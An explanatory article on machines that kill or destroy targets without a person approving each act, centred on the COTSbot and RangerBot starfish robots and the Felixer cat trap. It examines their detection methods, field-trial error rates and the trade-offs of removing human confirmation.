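# Removing human confirmation from machines that kill or destroy

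## What human confirmation is and which machines act without it

Human confirmation is a safeguard in machines that kill animals, destroy plants or attack military targets. When the machine finds something that matches its target, a person must look at what it found and approve the action before the machine carries it out. The confirmation step is the point at which the person must approve. Some machines never had this step, and others had it removed later. Without it, a machine can operate unattended, selecting a target and acting while no person is approving or watching.

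Much of the practical experience comes from pest control, but most of the vocabulary comes from the debate about weapons, partly because scholars were late to study the civilian machines. *The Dawning of the Ethics of Environmental Robots* (van Wynsberghe and Donhauser, 2017) found that scholars of robot ethics had paid almost no attention to robots that work in ecosystems. The paper proposed the word "ecobot" for a robot that plays a working part in an ecosystem, for instance by standing in for a predator. A robot that hunts starfish fits that description.

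### The stages of a harmful action

Take a robot that kills crown-of-thorns starfish, a coral-eating species, on the Great Barrier Reef. Each kill has six stages:

1. Search: the robot follows a course over the reef with its cameras running.
2. Detect: its software picks out a shape that might be a starfish.
3. Classify: the software sorts the shape as a target or a non-target, meaning any animal, person or object that the machine should not harm.
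4. Confirm: a person looks at the picture and approves or refuses.
5. Act: the robot injects the starfish with poison.
6. Record: the robot stores the picture, the place and the time.

Confirmation and recording are the only stages a designer can leave out and still have a machine that finds and kills starfish. Both cost money, and confirmation also needs a working link to a person who is awake.

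The usual terms for where that person stands are in, on and out of the loop. *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (Leveringhaus, 2022), a chapter on the ethics of autonomous weapons, explains them by what the operator does. An operator in the loop takes each decision to use force as it arises. An operator on the loop stands by and can override the weapon. A weapon that is out of the loop has no operator after deployment. If the operator does nothing, a weapon with an operator in the loop does not fire, but one with an operator on the loop goes ahead. The safeguard in the second case therefore depends on how much time the operator has to react.

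People still make decisions about an out-of-the-loop machine, but they make them earlier. As Leveringhaus points out, somebody has to program the weapon with its mission, and can restrict it to one category of target, such as enemy tanks. It is still hard to predict which tank the weapon will attack, or where and when. Automated and autonomous systems can both be out of the loop, but Leveringhaus treats this unpredictability as roughly what distinguishes the autonomous ones, and admits that the boundary is fluid.

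A middle course is abstention, a rule that the machine does not act, or asks a person, when it is unsure. *Robotic Supervised Autonomy* (Li, 2019), a review of robots in general, puts something close to this at the top of a four-level scale of supervision. Robots at that level work as reliably as an expert and consult a human expert when they need to.

### Counting the errors

Suppose that a trap for feral cats stands beside a track for a season and 10,100 animals walk past it. The counts are invented.

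| | Machine treats it as a target | Machine leaves it alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats (targets) | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other animals (non-targets) | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |
| Total | 140 | 9,960 | 10,100 |

The 50 other animals in the first column are false positives, non-targets that the machine treats as targets. The ten cats that walk on are false negatives, targets that it fails to recognise. Four rates follow from the same counts:

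- The false-positive rate is the share of non-targets encountered that the machine treats as targets: 50 of 10,000, or 0.5%.
- Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of targets encountered that it recognises: 90 of 100, or 90%.
- Precision is the share of its actions that hit a real target: 90 of 140, or 64%.
- The base rate is the share of real targets among everything it encounters: 100 of 10,100, or about 1%.

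A careful person who saw pictures of the 140 animals in the first column could reject the 50 mistakes, but would never be asked about the ten missed cats. Confirmation can reduce false positives, but it cannot reduce false negatives, and it adds to them when the person rejects a real target.

Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the machine. If the trapping works and only ten cats come past next season, along with the same 10,000 other animals, the machine will fire at nine cats and 50 others. Its precision will drop from 64% to 15%, although its false-positive rate and recall have not changed.

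A single figure for "accuracy" can hide all this. The invented trap in the table classifies 10,040 of 10,100 animals correctly, an accuracy of 99.4%, yet more than a third of its shots hit the wrong animal. Semana's *Crearon un robot para destruir una plaga marina* gives the same figure for RangerBot, a starfish robot of 2018, but calls it *precisión*, which in everyday Spanish can mean either accuracy or precision. If the figure is precision, about six injections in a thousand hit the wrong target. If it is accuracy, more than a third could, as with the trap.

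Real false-positive rates vary with the settings. Western Australia's conservation department, DBCA, tested the Felixer, a trap that sprays cats with a poison gel, in the state's jarrah forest. The device misidentified 0.02% of detections as targets in its conservative mode and 0.7% in its standard mode. It harmed none of the more than 9,000 native animals it detected, and DBCA judged the misidentified species to be safe because they do not groom themselves compulsively as cats do. How often a false positive kills therefore depends on the weapon and the victim.

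### Machines in use in 2025 and 2026

The starfish robot is probably the best-known case, but divers kill the starfish on the Great Barrier Reef today. In March 2026 the Reef Authority, the Australian agency that manages the marine park, had six vessels at work, each carrying six to ten divers who inject starfish with vinegar or ox bile. Its programme has removed almost 1.4 million starfish since 2012 in more than 160,000 diver hours, or fewer than nine per diver hour. Control still relied on divers on 2 December 2026, when Xinhua's *Scientists attract wild starfish using natural lure on Great Barrier Reef* (2026) described the work as labour-intensive because the animals are hard to find among coral.

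Robots have injected crown-of-thorns starfish with poison in trials. Researchers at the Queensland University of Technology (QUT) verified every identification by their COTSbot before it could inject, according to QUT's *COTSbot eliminating invasive reef species*. They later only monitored it as it worked autonomously, according to Cosmos' *Robot delivers lethal injection to crown of thorns starfish*. The team soon replaced the poison in its successor, RangerBot, with a tank of coral larvae, which the robot spread over damaged reef, according to Semana.

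The newest system for the reef finds starfish but does not kill them. *The COTS Surveillance System (CSS)* (Bainbridge, Armin and colleagues, 2025) describes a sled that a boat tows a few metres above the bottom while software searches the pictures for starfish. The software reached 87% accuracy. The field crew sees each detection on a tablet and can then snorkel down to check or call in the divers. The project delivered three of these systems to the Reef Authority in mid-2025. A false positive leads only to an unnecessary swim, so the system can tolerate an error rate that would be alarming in a machine that injects starfish.

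The Felixer, by contrast, kills unattended. Newer units combine an AI camera with lidar, which measures distance by laser, to tell cats from other animals and people. Under the Australian guidance page *Feral cat management tool*, land managers should first run each unit for at least two weeks in photo-only mode, which records animals without spraying them. They must not load the poison if the device has misidentified more than 0.5% of non-targets. On a plain reading, the standard mode in DBCA's forest would have failed that test.

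Victoria recently approved the device for use under permit on specified public land, according to Dempster's *New Felixer Cartridge Approved to Control Feral Cats in Victoria*. On 3 December, Georgie Purcell, a member of the state parliament, called the traps cruel and asked the environment minister to revoke the approval (Parliament of Victoria, 2025).

Lasers are used on a far larger scale against salmon lice, small crustaceans that feed on the fish's skin, mucus and blood. The Norwegian company Stingray hangs camera units in salmon pens. Software finds a louse on a passing fish, and a laser pulse burns it. AGI's *In Norvegia i robot IA sparano laser per 'spidocchiare' i salmoni* (2026) reports a top rate of five pulses a second, at any hour of the day. According to Stingray's *Fish Health Report 2025* (2026), more than 2,500 units were active and covered 112 million fish at the end of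 2025.

Stingray's customers employ the equivalent of more than 100 full-time operators to keep moving the laser units to where the fish are, but the operators play no part in firing the pulses. A machine can therefore have a person steering it and still kill without human confirmation.

How well the lasers work is still disputed. A 2020 trial by the Norwegian Institute of Marine Research compared three cages with lasers and three without for 54 days and, according to AGI, found no difference in the density of mobile lice. Stingray objects that the researchers did not use the system as intended and did not test whether the pulses killed lice. In *Control of salmon lice through optical delousing in commercial salmonid aquaculture*, Worm, Bulla and colleagues (2025) studied the whole Norwegian coast in 2023 and found that farms with lasers were half as likely to need another delousing treatment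 in a given week.

Stingray staff took part in that study. It compares farms that chose lasers with farms that did not, so better management could explain some of the gap. The company answers that before the lasers were installed, the same farms had needed about as many treatments as others. For 2025, a warmer year, the company estimates a smaller difference, with a weekly probability of 8% against 12%. These figures cover lice and treatments, not the rate of false positives, in which the laser targets the salmon itself.

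Weeding lasers are even faster. *AI-powered LaserWeeder scans 150 million images to identify weeds* (Loria, 2026) gives the LaserWeeder G2's top rate as 10,000 weeds a minute. At one second per weed, a person would need about two and three-quarter hours to approve a minute's work. Farmers instead give their input before the machine starts weeding. With software that the maker, Carbon Robotics, introduced in 2026, they look through small pictures from their own fields and tag a few plants as crop or weed, according to The Robot Report. Carbon Robotics says the software then identifies and eliminates plants in real time.

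Speed is also why navies accepted guns that fire without a person approving each target. The US Navy's Phalanx, in service since 1980, combines a radar with a rapid-fire gun. Once the crew switches it to automatic, it finds, tracks and fires at incoming missiles by itself. The crew is on the loop because they can stop it, but they have only seconds to act.

Attack drones vary in how much human confirmation they require. Pilots steer most of the small explosive drones in the war in Ukraine and pick the targets, although some models can fly the last stretch alone if jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Israel's Harpy, a much older design, circles until it detects an enemy radar signal, then dives at the source without human approval.

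### Devices that never had a confirmation step

A machine that acts without human confirmation looks better or worse depending on what it replaces. A robot that injects starfish would replace a diver, who sees each animal before injecting it. A cat trap may replace a person with a rifle, or it may replace poison bait, which nobody watches.

Government agencies routinely use poison baits. Victoria's environment department, DEECA, notified neighbours of buried baits and "canid pest ejectors" on public land from January to July 2025 (*Notification of 1080 PEST ANIMAL baiting program*, 2024). An ejector shoots poison into the mouth of an animal that tugs at it. The programme uses 1080, the same poison that the Felixer sprays. Staff can make baits somewhat selective by how they place them, since only some animals dig, but a bait cannot examine the animal that eats it. The same is true of land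 mines and of spring guns, which fire when someone touches a wire. In terms of the six stages, all of these devices go straight from detection to action. They do not classify their targets, and they normally leave no picture of what they killed.

Compared with a bait, the Felixer adds two stages, classification and a photograph of every animal that crosses its beam, and removes none. *Feral cat management tool* rates it as more targeted than traditional baits. On farms, too, no one approved each death under the older methods, whether of a louse in a warm bath or a weed under a herbicide sprayer. Salmon farmers without lasers use medicines, mechanical removal, fresh water or heat, and AGI notes that some of these treatments stress and injure the fish.

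The comparison can also make the machine look better than it is. A land mine is a poor standard for judging anything, and so is bait in places where a shooter or a diver could do the work.

Three questions arise for every machine of this kind. Is removing the person who approves each act justified, given what the machine replaces? How rarely must the machine mistake a non-target for a target, and how much testing would show that it meets that standard? Who later reviews the record of its acts, and can that person switch the machine off?

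## The starfish robot: from approved injections to autonomous ones

COTSbot, short for crown-of-thorns starfish robot, is an underwater vehicle 1.35 m long with a syringe on an extending arm. Matthew Dunbabin and Feras Dayoub built it at QUT to kill the starfish, which cause an estimated 40% of the Great Barrier Reef's loss of coral cover.

### The first detector

Dunbabin began in the early 2000s with a machine that would only find starfish and report their position to divers. *Toward Robust Image Detection of Crown-of-Thorns Starfish for Autonomous Population Monitoring* (Clement, Dunbabin and Wyeth, 2005) describes the software, which searched pictures for the texture of the thorns. Colour and shape are poor guides because red light fades fast under water and the animals curl up or hide in the coral.

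The program works on a grey version of the picture. It compares the brightness of each pixel, g_c, with the brightness g_p of its eight neighbours, and counts the neighbours that are at least as bright:

LBP = Σ s(g_p − g_c), where s(x) is 1 if x ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise

The letters stand for local binary pattern. Since only the sign of each difference matters, the count stays the same when the whole picture gets darker. The program tallies the counts over a block of the picture and compares the tally with 27 stored samples, 12 of starfish and 15 of coral and other surfaces. It then gives the block the label of the closest sample.

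On 80 pictures, the program correctly judged whether a starfish was present in 65% and counted the starfish correctly in 48%. It missed the starfish altogether in 17% and mistook something else for a starfish in 31%. The 65%, 17% and 31% add up to 113%, so they must overlap or have different denominators. The paper's conclusion describes the 65% differently, as the share of pictures with starfish in which the program found one.

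ASME's *Underwater Drone Hunts Coral-Eating Crown-of-Thorns Starfish*, a profile of the robot from an American engineering society, still gives the early detector's accuracy as about 65%. Dunbabin found it hard to improve the accuracy because some corals are spiky like the starfish.

The software produced false positives in nearly a third of pictures, so it could not have guided a syringe. Nobody planned to use it for that, because the poison used at the time required too many injections.

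### One injection instead of twenty

Before 2014, divers had to inject each starfish many times because each of its roughly 20 arms needed its own dose. QUT (2015) reports up to 20 injections per starfish, and QUT's later project page, *Eliminating invasive reef species*, reports more than 10. A robot would have had to hold its place in moving water and inject one arm after another, including some hidden under the coral, and Dunbabin shelved the idea of a robot that kills starfish.

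Researchers at James Cook University then found that a single injection of bile salts worked just as well. ASME describes the reaction as an allergy, in which the starfish falls apart within hours. The robot now only had to find the starfish and inject it once, and Dunbabin called the discovery "the game changer". COTSbot carries two litres of poison, enough for 200 doses of 10 ml, so it could kill 200 starfish on one trip instead of the ten it could have killed at 20 injections each.

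### Recognising a starfish and hitting it

QUT still needed a far better detector. Dayoub started with hundreds of pictures from YouTube and other sites, but most were flattering shots for tourists. The team got better material by attaching cameras to the divers who were killing starfish.

Dayoub, Dunbabin and Corke (2015), in *Robotic detection and tracking of Crown-of-Thorns starfish*, combined a method for recognising a starfish with a method for following it. For recognition they used a random forest, a large set of decision trees that each vote on whether a patch of the picture shows a starfish. The share of votes serves as a probability. To follow the animal they used a particle filter, which keeps many guesses, called particles, about where in the picture the starfish lies. For each new frame the filter takes three steps:

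1. It shifts every guess by the motion it has measured since the last frame.
2. It weights each guess by the random forest's probability at that spot.
3. It drops the guesses with little weight and copies those with a lot, so that they gather on the starfish.

A robot needs such a system because it has to keep track of one animal while manoeuvring. Using evidence from many frames should also reduce the harm from a single misread frame. The team tested the system in a laboratory, using a robotic arm to move the camera at different speeds and heights over life-size pictures of starfish on a reef.

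Live starfish have venomous spines, so the team 3D-printed models for other laboratory tests. As the detector improved, it stopped classifying the models as starfish, so the team covered the floor with vinyl stickers printed from the divers' photographs, which the syringe sometimes pierced. Some stickers showed starfish so deep in the coral that the robot should leave them alone, because a diver has to free any needle that gets stuck in coral.

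The cameras work best 1.1 m above the coral, because the picture loses focus closer in, and starfish and coral blur together higher up. The arm reaches only 0.9 m, so the robot searches at 1.1 m, drops to 0.9 m when it detects a starfish, fires the syringe, pulls it back and climbs again, all in about five seconds. If it flew at 0.9 m all the time, it would run a high risk of hitting the coral.

The recognition software runs on board, on a graphics processor that draws less than 20 watts. It processes more than seven pictures a second, according to Vision Systems Design's *Autonomous underwater vehicle designed to destroy harmful starfish successfully deployed*. The 2005 program took just over two minutes per picture.

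COTSbot can search for up to eight hours. To use all 200 doses in that time, it would have to inject a starfish every two and a half minutes, which is slow enough for one person to easily approve each injection. Speed is a reason to drop the confirmation step for a weeding laser, but it was not one for COTSbot. Scale was a better reason, because Dunbabin imagined fleets of 10 or 100 robots. At full pace, 100 robots would need about 40 approvals a minute and 100 working links to the surface.

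### From approval to monitoring

The robot's first sea trials, in Moreton Bay near Brisbane, ended around the start of September 2015 and tested only its mechanical parts and navigation. QUT planned to take it to the reef later that month, with a person verifying each identification before the robot could inject. The robot was to begin working autonomously in December.

The robot's completed reef trials were reported in October 2016. For much of the trials, a tether connected the robot to a boat with Wi-Fi. Researchers used the robot's cameras to verify each starfish it had identified, and approved each injection before it happened. Australian Geographic's *New killer robot set to destroy pests on the Great Barrier Reef* quotes Dunbabin as saying that all processing took place on board. The robot could recognise starfish without the boat, so the team could remove the approval step without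 changing the rest of the machine.

The researchers let the robot inject without approval once they judged that it worked well under supervision, and they then monitored its autonomous runs. In the usual terms, they moved from in the loop to on the loop. QUT gave no threshold for this change, such as a number of approved injections or a maximum share of refusals. It also did not say whether the people monitoring the robot could stop a strike, which they would have had at most five seconds to do. No account describes the robot working unattended.

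The evidence for the autonomous runs is weaker than the number of reports suggests, because Vision Systems Design, Cosmos and IMechE, the British mechanical engineers' institution, describe the change in almost the same words, evidently from one QUT announcement. QUT's own pages do not quite match these reports. Its COTSbot page mentions only a reef trial in which people verified each identification. When QUT launched the successor in 2018, it credited the new robot with "autonomous rather than tethered operation", as though COTSbot had always been tethered. COTSbot may have made some autonomous runs late in a mostly tethered trial, which would fit all of these accounts. How many starfish it injected on any such runs is unknown.

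When the robot was unsure whether something was a starfish, it abstained from injecting and took a photograph for a person to check later. The person's answer came too late to decide what happened to that animal, but the team fed it back into the system, where it could improve later decisions. The robot could abstain with little loss because QUT always meant divers to follow a few days behind and kill the starfish it had left. A missed starfish therefore mattered less than a wrong injection, and Dayoub described the goal as avoiding any false positives. Abstention does not help when the software is confident and wrong, but a person who approves each injection might catch such a mistake.

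### RangerBot

The successor, RangerBot, weighs 15 kg, half as much as COTSbot. It navigates by camera alone, without the acoustic sensors that made COTSbot expensive. The team hoped to build it for between $5,000 and $10,000, about an eighth of COTSbot's cost. A $750,000 prize from a Google competition paid for the development. A new user can learn in 15 minutes to run it from a tablet, according to QUT's *Robot reef protector sees a new way to check Great Barrier Reef* (2018).

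In the same announcement, Dunbabin said RangerBot can start an injection "once the identification is confirmed", but did not specify whether a person or the software confirms it. QUT described the robot as extensively tested in the laboratory and on the reef, but it still needed more operational testing and approvals. In *Vision system guides robotic starfish assassin* (October 2018), Vision Systems Design expected the robot to start work near the reef soon.

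RangerBot was next used to spread coral larvae. QUT says it can spread three million larvae in three hours and reports a 100% success rate in delivering them to damaged reefs. If the robot misjudges a spot, it wastes some larvae but kills nothing, so larvae are a far easier cargo for an autonomous machine than poison. The project page still lists pest control among the robot's proven capabilities.

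### The counts behind 99% and 99.4%

ASME credits COTSbot with 99% accuracy after several hundred runs, at about 20 a day. QUT has claimed 99.4% for RangerBot since 2018. Neither figure comes with the number of pictures or animals tested, the number of errors or a definition of accuracy, and no published counts have been found for either. The 99.4% could mean one mistake in 160 pictures or 60 in 10,000.

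| System | Figure | What it measures | Published counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture detector (2005) | 65% | Pictures judged correctly | 80 pictures |
| COTSbot | 99% | "Accuracy", undefined | None, only "several hundred runs" |
| RangerBot (2018) | 99.4% | "Accuracy", undefined | None |
| Towed surveillance sled (2025) | 87% | Balance of precision and recall | 1,499 pictures with 1,004 marked starfish |

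In the tethered trials, a researcher accepted or refused each injection the robot proposed. The numbers of proposals and refusals would have shown how often the robot was about to inject the wrong thing, and so whether it was ready to work without approval. QUT's accounts of the trials do not give these numbers.

Results for the sled that now surveys the reef are reported more fully. Its 87% is an F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R) and is high only when both are. That score treats each picture separately, but the 1,004 marked starfish were 61 animals, each visible in about 16 frames, and the software needs to detect each animal only once. Bainbridge and colleagues report that it found about 92% of the animals with a precision of 93%, or roughly 56 starfish found, five missed and four false alarms. They warn that the results are noisy with only 61 animals.

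If each of those detections had triggered an injection, about one in 14 would have hit something other than a starfish. The test conditions also favored high precision, which falls where targets are rare. Starfish appeared in 61% of the test pictures, but the team marked them in only about 7,000 of the more than 640,000 pictures it took on the field trips.

A detector that is right 99.4% of the time with one camera on one reef may do much worse elsewhere. The sled's first model learned from 26,000 marked starfish, mostly in pictures from other equipment, and scored only 64% on the sled's own pictures. Adding 8,200 examples from the sled's new cameras raised the score to 87%. None of this proves the QUT figures wrong, and COTSbot should get a clearer view than the sled because it looks at the coral from 1.1 m away instead of three to five metres.

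The sharpest public doubts about the robots come from a competitor. In *Crown of Thorns Starfish On the Great Barrier Reef*, Alicia Dunn reports finding no online video of COTSbot or RangerBot injecting a starfish, and no mention of RangerBot injections after 2018. Dunn belongs to Down Deep Drones, an Australian company that offers a rival starfish-injecting drone for under $5,000, and her article was a draft still in peer review. The missing video is weak evidence, since ASME's profile, based on interviews with the team, describes COTSbot injecting many starfish. Still, the robot's cameras sent pictures of each approved injection to the boat, so footage could easily exist, and releasing it would settle the question.

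Dunn's alternative has a pilot at the controls who makes every decision to inject. Its record is no stronger. The company took a prototype to Cairns in 2018 and found no organisation that would use it. Another firm, Oakford Offshore, tried a remotely operated injector on the reef in 2016 and saw only two starfish on the trip.

### Divers still do the killing

In 2025 the reef's control programme could kill starfish only by hand, according to the COTS Control Innovation Program's *Synthesis and Impact Report*, which covers research from 2021 to 2024. The Innovation Program paid for robotics and image recognition only to find starfish. Its research into new ways of controlling them dealt with chemical attractants and protecting the fish that eat them.

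There is a practical reason to start with detection. According to Reef Authority figures cited by Dunn, divers killed 50,227 starfish in 16,657 hours in 2023–24, or about three an hour. An injection takes seconds, so divers must spend most of each hour on other things, mainly finding the starfish. A robot that injected faster would therefore save little time.

The usual way to search a whole reef is the manta tow, in which a boat pulls an observer along the surface for two minutes at a time. It takes up only about 10% of the crews' field time, but its results determine where they spend the rest. An older study cited by Bainbridge and colleagues found that it typically detects around 5% of the starfish that other diver surveys find. Missing an outbreak can lead to the loss of a great deal of coral, so recall is the priority in a survey.

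The crew can confirm or reject each of the sled's detections on a tablet while the boat is moving. They often have too little time to look carefully, so they can go through the detections again on a laptop at the end of the day. The system logs the confirmations, which later help train the software.

The sled's developers had also hoped to automate more of the steering, but their terrain-following software got no further than a test version because reefs are so uneven. An operator still has to watch constantly for coral ahead. An injecting robot has to work much closer to the coral, so recognising the starfish may not be the hardest part of its job. Bainbridge and colleagues mention automated culling once, among the methods that their system might one day help to test.

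## The cat trap: field trials of a device that poisons unattended

The Felixer doesn't have to search or move, which are two of the hardest parts of the starfish robot's job. It stands unattended beside a track or fence and sprays passing cats from up to four metres away. The research on it is also much fuller than QUT's research on its robots. Australian researchers have published how many animals of each species walked past and how many the device classified as targets.

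### How the trap decides

The early models had no image recognition. Read, Bowden and colleagues (2019), in *Target Specificity of the Felixer Grooming “Trap”*, describe four lasers that each measure the distance to whatever crosses their beam. Two "activation" beams run side by side at the height of a cat's body, with one "blocking" beam above them and another below. The trap fires only if an animal meets five conditions:

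1. It breaks both activation beams at once, which takes a body at least 25 cm long.
2. It stays below the top beam, 46 cm from the ground. People, vehicles and upright kangaroos do not.
3. Its belly clears the bottom beam, so that only its legs break it, and only briefly. Wombats and possums are too low-slung.
4. The activation beams measure nearly the same distance, to within 30 cm. The animal is then side-on, and the gel will land on its flank.
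5. It moves from one activation beam to the other at a walking pace. Most cats and foxes took between 0.25 and 0.6 seconds.

The software takes 0.15 seconds to accept a target and less than 0.04 seconds to fire, and the gel travels at 60 metres a second. A cat walking at 5 km/h moves only about 36 cm between the start of that sequence and a hit at full range. Anyone who had to approve the shot would have to do so in that time, about a quarter of a second.

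The cat later licks the gel off its fur. Each cartridge of gel held 12 mg of the poison 1080 in the first trials and 8 mg in later ones, several times what it takes to kill a cat.

Operators can choose how strict the software is. Wayne, Chambers and colleagues (2023), in *Felixer™ grooming trap trial, 2020–23*, explain that the conservative setting puts extra limits on height, speed and leg movement. It spares more wildlife but misses more cats than the standard setting.

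No setting can distinguish a feral cat from a pet, so Read and colleagues kept their traps at least 5 km from any home. They also had a collar tag in development that would switch off a nearby trap. Operators must complete an accreditation package before they receive any cartridges, according to *Feral cat management tool*.

### Testing without poison

In photo-only mode, the trap photographs each animal and logs whether it would have fired. A person later reviews several weeks of these decisions in bulk, identifying the animal in each picture. This restores human checking as a test in which no animal dies from the trap's mistakes.

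Read and colleagues relied mainly on this mode at five sites in South Australia, from desert to farmland. The traps recorded 1,335 events. They correctly selected all five foxes and 82% of 66 cats, and ignored all 269 people, 226 vehicles and 95 brush-tailed possums. They also wrongly selected several kinds of animal:

| Non-target | Wrongly selected | Passes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poultry | 11 | 62 | 18% |
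| Tammar wallabies | 21 | 218 | 10% |
| Dogs | 2 | 25 | 8% |
| Kangaroos | 8 | 189 | 4% |

The sensor logs show that most of the wallaby errors came from a single trap, where nobody had cleared away a rock that blocked the bottom beam. Some kangaroos and one of the dogs crouched below the top beam. The other dog was a pug, which has proportions similar to a cat's. Poultry walk at a height and pace that fit the trap's rules for identifying a cat.

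The traps missed 12 cats. Six crossed at too sharp an angle, five passed a trap whose bottom beam hit sloping ground, and one was too small. Levelling the ground around the traps could have prevented many of the errors, both missed cats and false detections.

The strength of the evidence from a photo-only test depends on why the animal fails the conditions. In *Felixer™ Grooming Trap Non-Target Safety Trial*, Chambers, Dunlop and Wayne (2020) put traps in pens with four numbats, small termite-eating marsupials, at Perth Zoo. The numbats set off the sensors 793 times, breaking the bottom beam in 776 of those cases, and the traps never selected one as a target. Four animals are enough to show that numbats are built too low to be mistaken for cats, but four would be too few to test a species that meets the conditions on some passes and not on others.

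### The paddock trial

Moseby, McGregor and Read ran the first trial to measure the effect on a cat population, and published it in 2020 as *Effectiveness of the Felixer grooming trap for the control of feral cats*. They set 20 traps, loaded with poison, for 41 days in a fenced desert paddock of 26 km² that held about 50 feral cats. A neighbouring paddock of 37 km², which had cats but no traps, served as the control. They decided in advance that the traps had to fire at more than 60% of passing cats and less than 5% of passing non-targets.

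The traps met both. They fired at 33 of 43 passing cats (77%) and at none of 1,024 non-targets. The estimated number of cats fell from 48 to 17. Cat tracks fell from 14 to four per kilometre, while those in the control paddock stayed at about eight. The traps had probably or certainly sprayed 16 recognisable cats, and none of them appeared on camera again.

The trial also shows why people want such a machine. Installing the traps took about 18 hours of work, and they killed nearly two cats for each of those hours. Just outside the reserve, trappers and shooters had needed about 800 hours to remove 72 cats.

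However, the 5% criterion was lenient. The traps could have fired at 51 non-target animals and still met it, even though most of the animals they sprayed would then not have been cats.

The zero also covers a narrower range of animals than a reader might expect from a total of 1,024. That total includes 201 vehicles, 30 people and 246 events that nobody could identify, which leaves 547 identified animals. Of these, 358 were birds and 165 were burrowing bettongs, small relatives of the kangaroo. Two of the traps recorded 78% of the birds because wagtails and other small species kept standing in front of them. The tally lists no kangaroos, wallabies or poultry, the animals that had caused most of the errors in the earlier study.

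The 77% figure counts only cats that walked in front of the trap. Separate cameras facing the traps recorded ten other approaches by cats that never appeared in the traps' own pictures, apparently because the cats turned away.

Another trial with poison, on a Kangaroo Island farm, had a similar outcome. Six traps fired at 13 of 20 cats and at none of more than 1,300 other animals, according to Landscape South Australia's *Successful toxic trial of grooming traps complete*.

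### Devils and quolls

*Is the Felixer cat control device safe for marsupial carnivores?* (Rickards, Read and colleagues, 2022) is about several native Tasmanian carnivores that are roughly the size of a cat. The team ran traps in photo-only mode at nine field sites and two wildlife parks in Tasmania, and added data on quolls from a reserve in New South Wales. The traps recorded 4,376 passes by animals the team could identify.

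The team expected trouble with quolls, spotted marsupial predators. The traps selected one of 507 spotted-tailed quolls and none of 154 eastern quolls. A spotted-tailed quoll weighs about as much as a cat but has shorter legs, so its body probably blocks the bottom beam. Most quolls also ran past with their legs bunched together or stretched out, while the cats walked.

Tasmanian devils are shaped and move like cats, and the traps selected them as targets in 23.1% of 528 passes, compared with only 48% of passes by cats. If devils passed a trap slightly more than twice as often as cats, it would spray about as many devils as cats.

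A Tasmanian devil sprayed by the trap will not necessarily die. By the toxicity figures Rickards and colleagues use, a full 8 mg cartridge would kill about half of devils weighing 1.9 kg, and it would take several to kill a typical adult. The team worried mainly about young devils and about adults that a trap hits repeatedly. Devils are endangered, and the team suggested using the trap on offshore islands that have none.

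Nearly all of these tests used a looser setting called "aggressive". The conservative setting might spare more devils, but the team had too few passes to tell.

John Read, a co-author of this study and the two South Australian ones, was chief executive of the company developing the trap, which is a reason for caution about the favourable results. The error rate for devils, the worst for any well-sampled species in these trials, was still published.

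### Thirty months in the Strzelecki Desert

The longest test ran from March 2021 to August 2023 in Sturt National Park, in the far north-west of New South Wales. Pedler, Read and colleagues ran up to nine poison-loaded traps at a time, for 4,642 trap-nights (*Operational field trialling of Felixer™ grooming traps*, 2024). The traps fired at 292 of 1,144 passing cats and at 11 non-targets. Pedler and colleagues put the traps' specificity, the share of non-targets left alone, at 99.93%.

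That percentage depends heavily on what passed the traps. About 70% of the non-target events involved small rodents, vehicles, wind-blown debris, or something else with no animal visible. None of these looks much like a cat, although one trap fired at a tumbleweed during a dust storm. In nine of the other ten mistakes, a trap fired at a kangaroo moving slowly on all fours. In standard mode, the traps fired at five of 222 passing kangaroos, or 2.25%, more than 30 times the overall error rate. In conservative mode, they fired at four of 979, or 0.41%.

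The last mistake involved a greater bilby, a threatened burrowing marsupial, which passed a trap in standard mode. The researchers had dragged the track smooth to look for cat prints, and this had changed the ground in front of the sensors.

The national parks service allowed only conservative mode for the first 24 months. The price was missed cats. Traps fired at 20–23% of passing cats in conservative mode and at 40–43% in standard mode. (The passes listed by model add up to more than the total of 1,144, so these shares are approximate.)

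The traps fired at nine cats with satellite collars, and six died. A jammed latch saved one of the survivors and a software delay of 0.06 seconds saved another. In the main trial area, the team knew of 24 survivors among 190 cats. In 18 of those cases, staff had loaded too few capsules, so the trap made a loud noise but sprayed nothing. The team tracked one male for nine months after a firing of this kind. He stayed in the area, but no trap photographed him again. Another male survived three shots from two traps in 2022 and died after a fourth in 2024.

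The machines also needed a lot of attention. Each model was out of action for 15–18% of its nights on average, and every unit went back to the manufacturer at least once. Unattended killing cost A$274 per cat in July 2023, when cats were plentiful, and A$597 in August. A professional shooter at the same site, who looked at each animal and decided whether to shoot it, cost about as much, at A$299 per cat in one campaign and A$571 in another.

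Cameras recorded fewer than half as many cats in the area with traps as in open country next to it. Pedler and colleagues had only one area of each kind, and the two differed in other ways, so they don't attribute the whole difference to the traps.

### What changes when the poison goes in

DBCA's trial in Western Australia's jarrah forest compared photo-only mode with live operation. Wayne and colleagues used units without image recognition. In conservative mode, the traps wrongly selected one of 4,296 animals, a tammar wallaby (the 0.02% error rate given earlier). In standard mode, they wrongly selected 28 of 3,733 (the 0.7% rate): 18 woylies, which are small bettongs, five western grey kangaroos, four tammar wallabies and one western brush wallaby.

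When checking a device against the national limit of 0.5%, the pesticide regulator leaves out woylies and western grey kangaroos, which both tolerate large doses of 1080, so the 0.7% figure does not apply. By the regulator's method, standard mode had an error rate in the photo-only test of 0.1% at Central Perup and 1.5% at Yackelup, where the team had placed traps so that as many tammar wallabies as possible would encounter them. The 1.5% was two wallabies among 133 animals. One wallaby would still have exceeded the limit, at 0.75%, so a short test near the wrong species can easily determine whether the device passes.

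The traps recognised cats less often once they held poison. The share recognised fell from 52% to 31% in conservative mode and from 65% to 42% in standard mode. Wayne and colleagues are not certain why, but they think the most likely reason is that sprayed cats die or change their behaviour.

In an invented example, a big cat and a small cat each walk past a trap ten times. The trap always recognises the big cat and never the small one, so in photo-only mode it selects ten of 20 passes, or 50%. With poison, it sprays and kills the big cat on its first pass, while the small cat still walks past ten times. The trap now selects one of 11 passes, or 9%, with the same software. A photo-only test can therefore overstate a trap's recall in use.

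The share of cats that the trap eventually sprays matters more for control than the share of passes on which it sprays, because a missed cat may come back another night. In the four jarrah forest trials, the traps sprayed between 33% and 100% of the cats thought to have walked in front of one.

Photo-only mode also has a more basic weakness, because somebody has to recognise the animal in the picture. In the jarrah forest, the team could not identify the animal in about 10% of all detections, even with extra cameras beside the traps.

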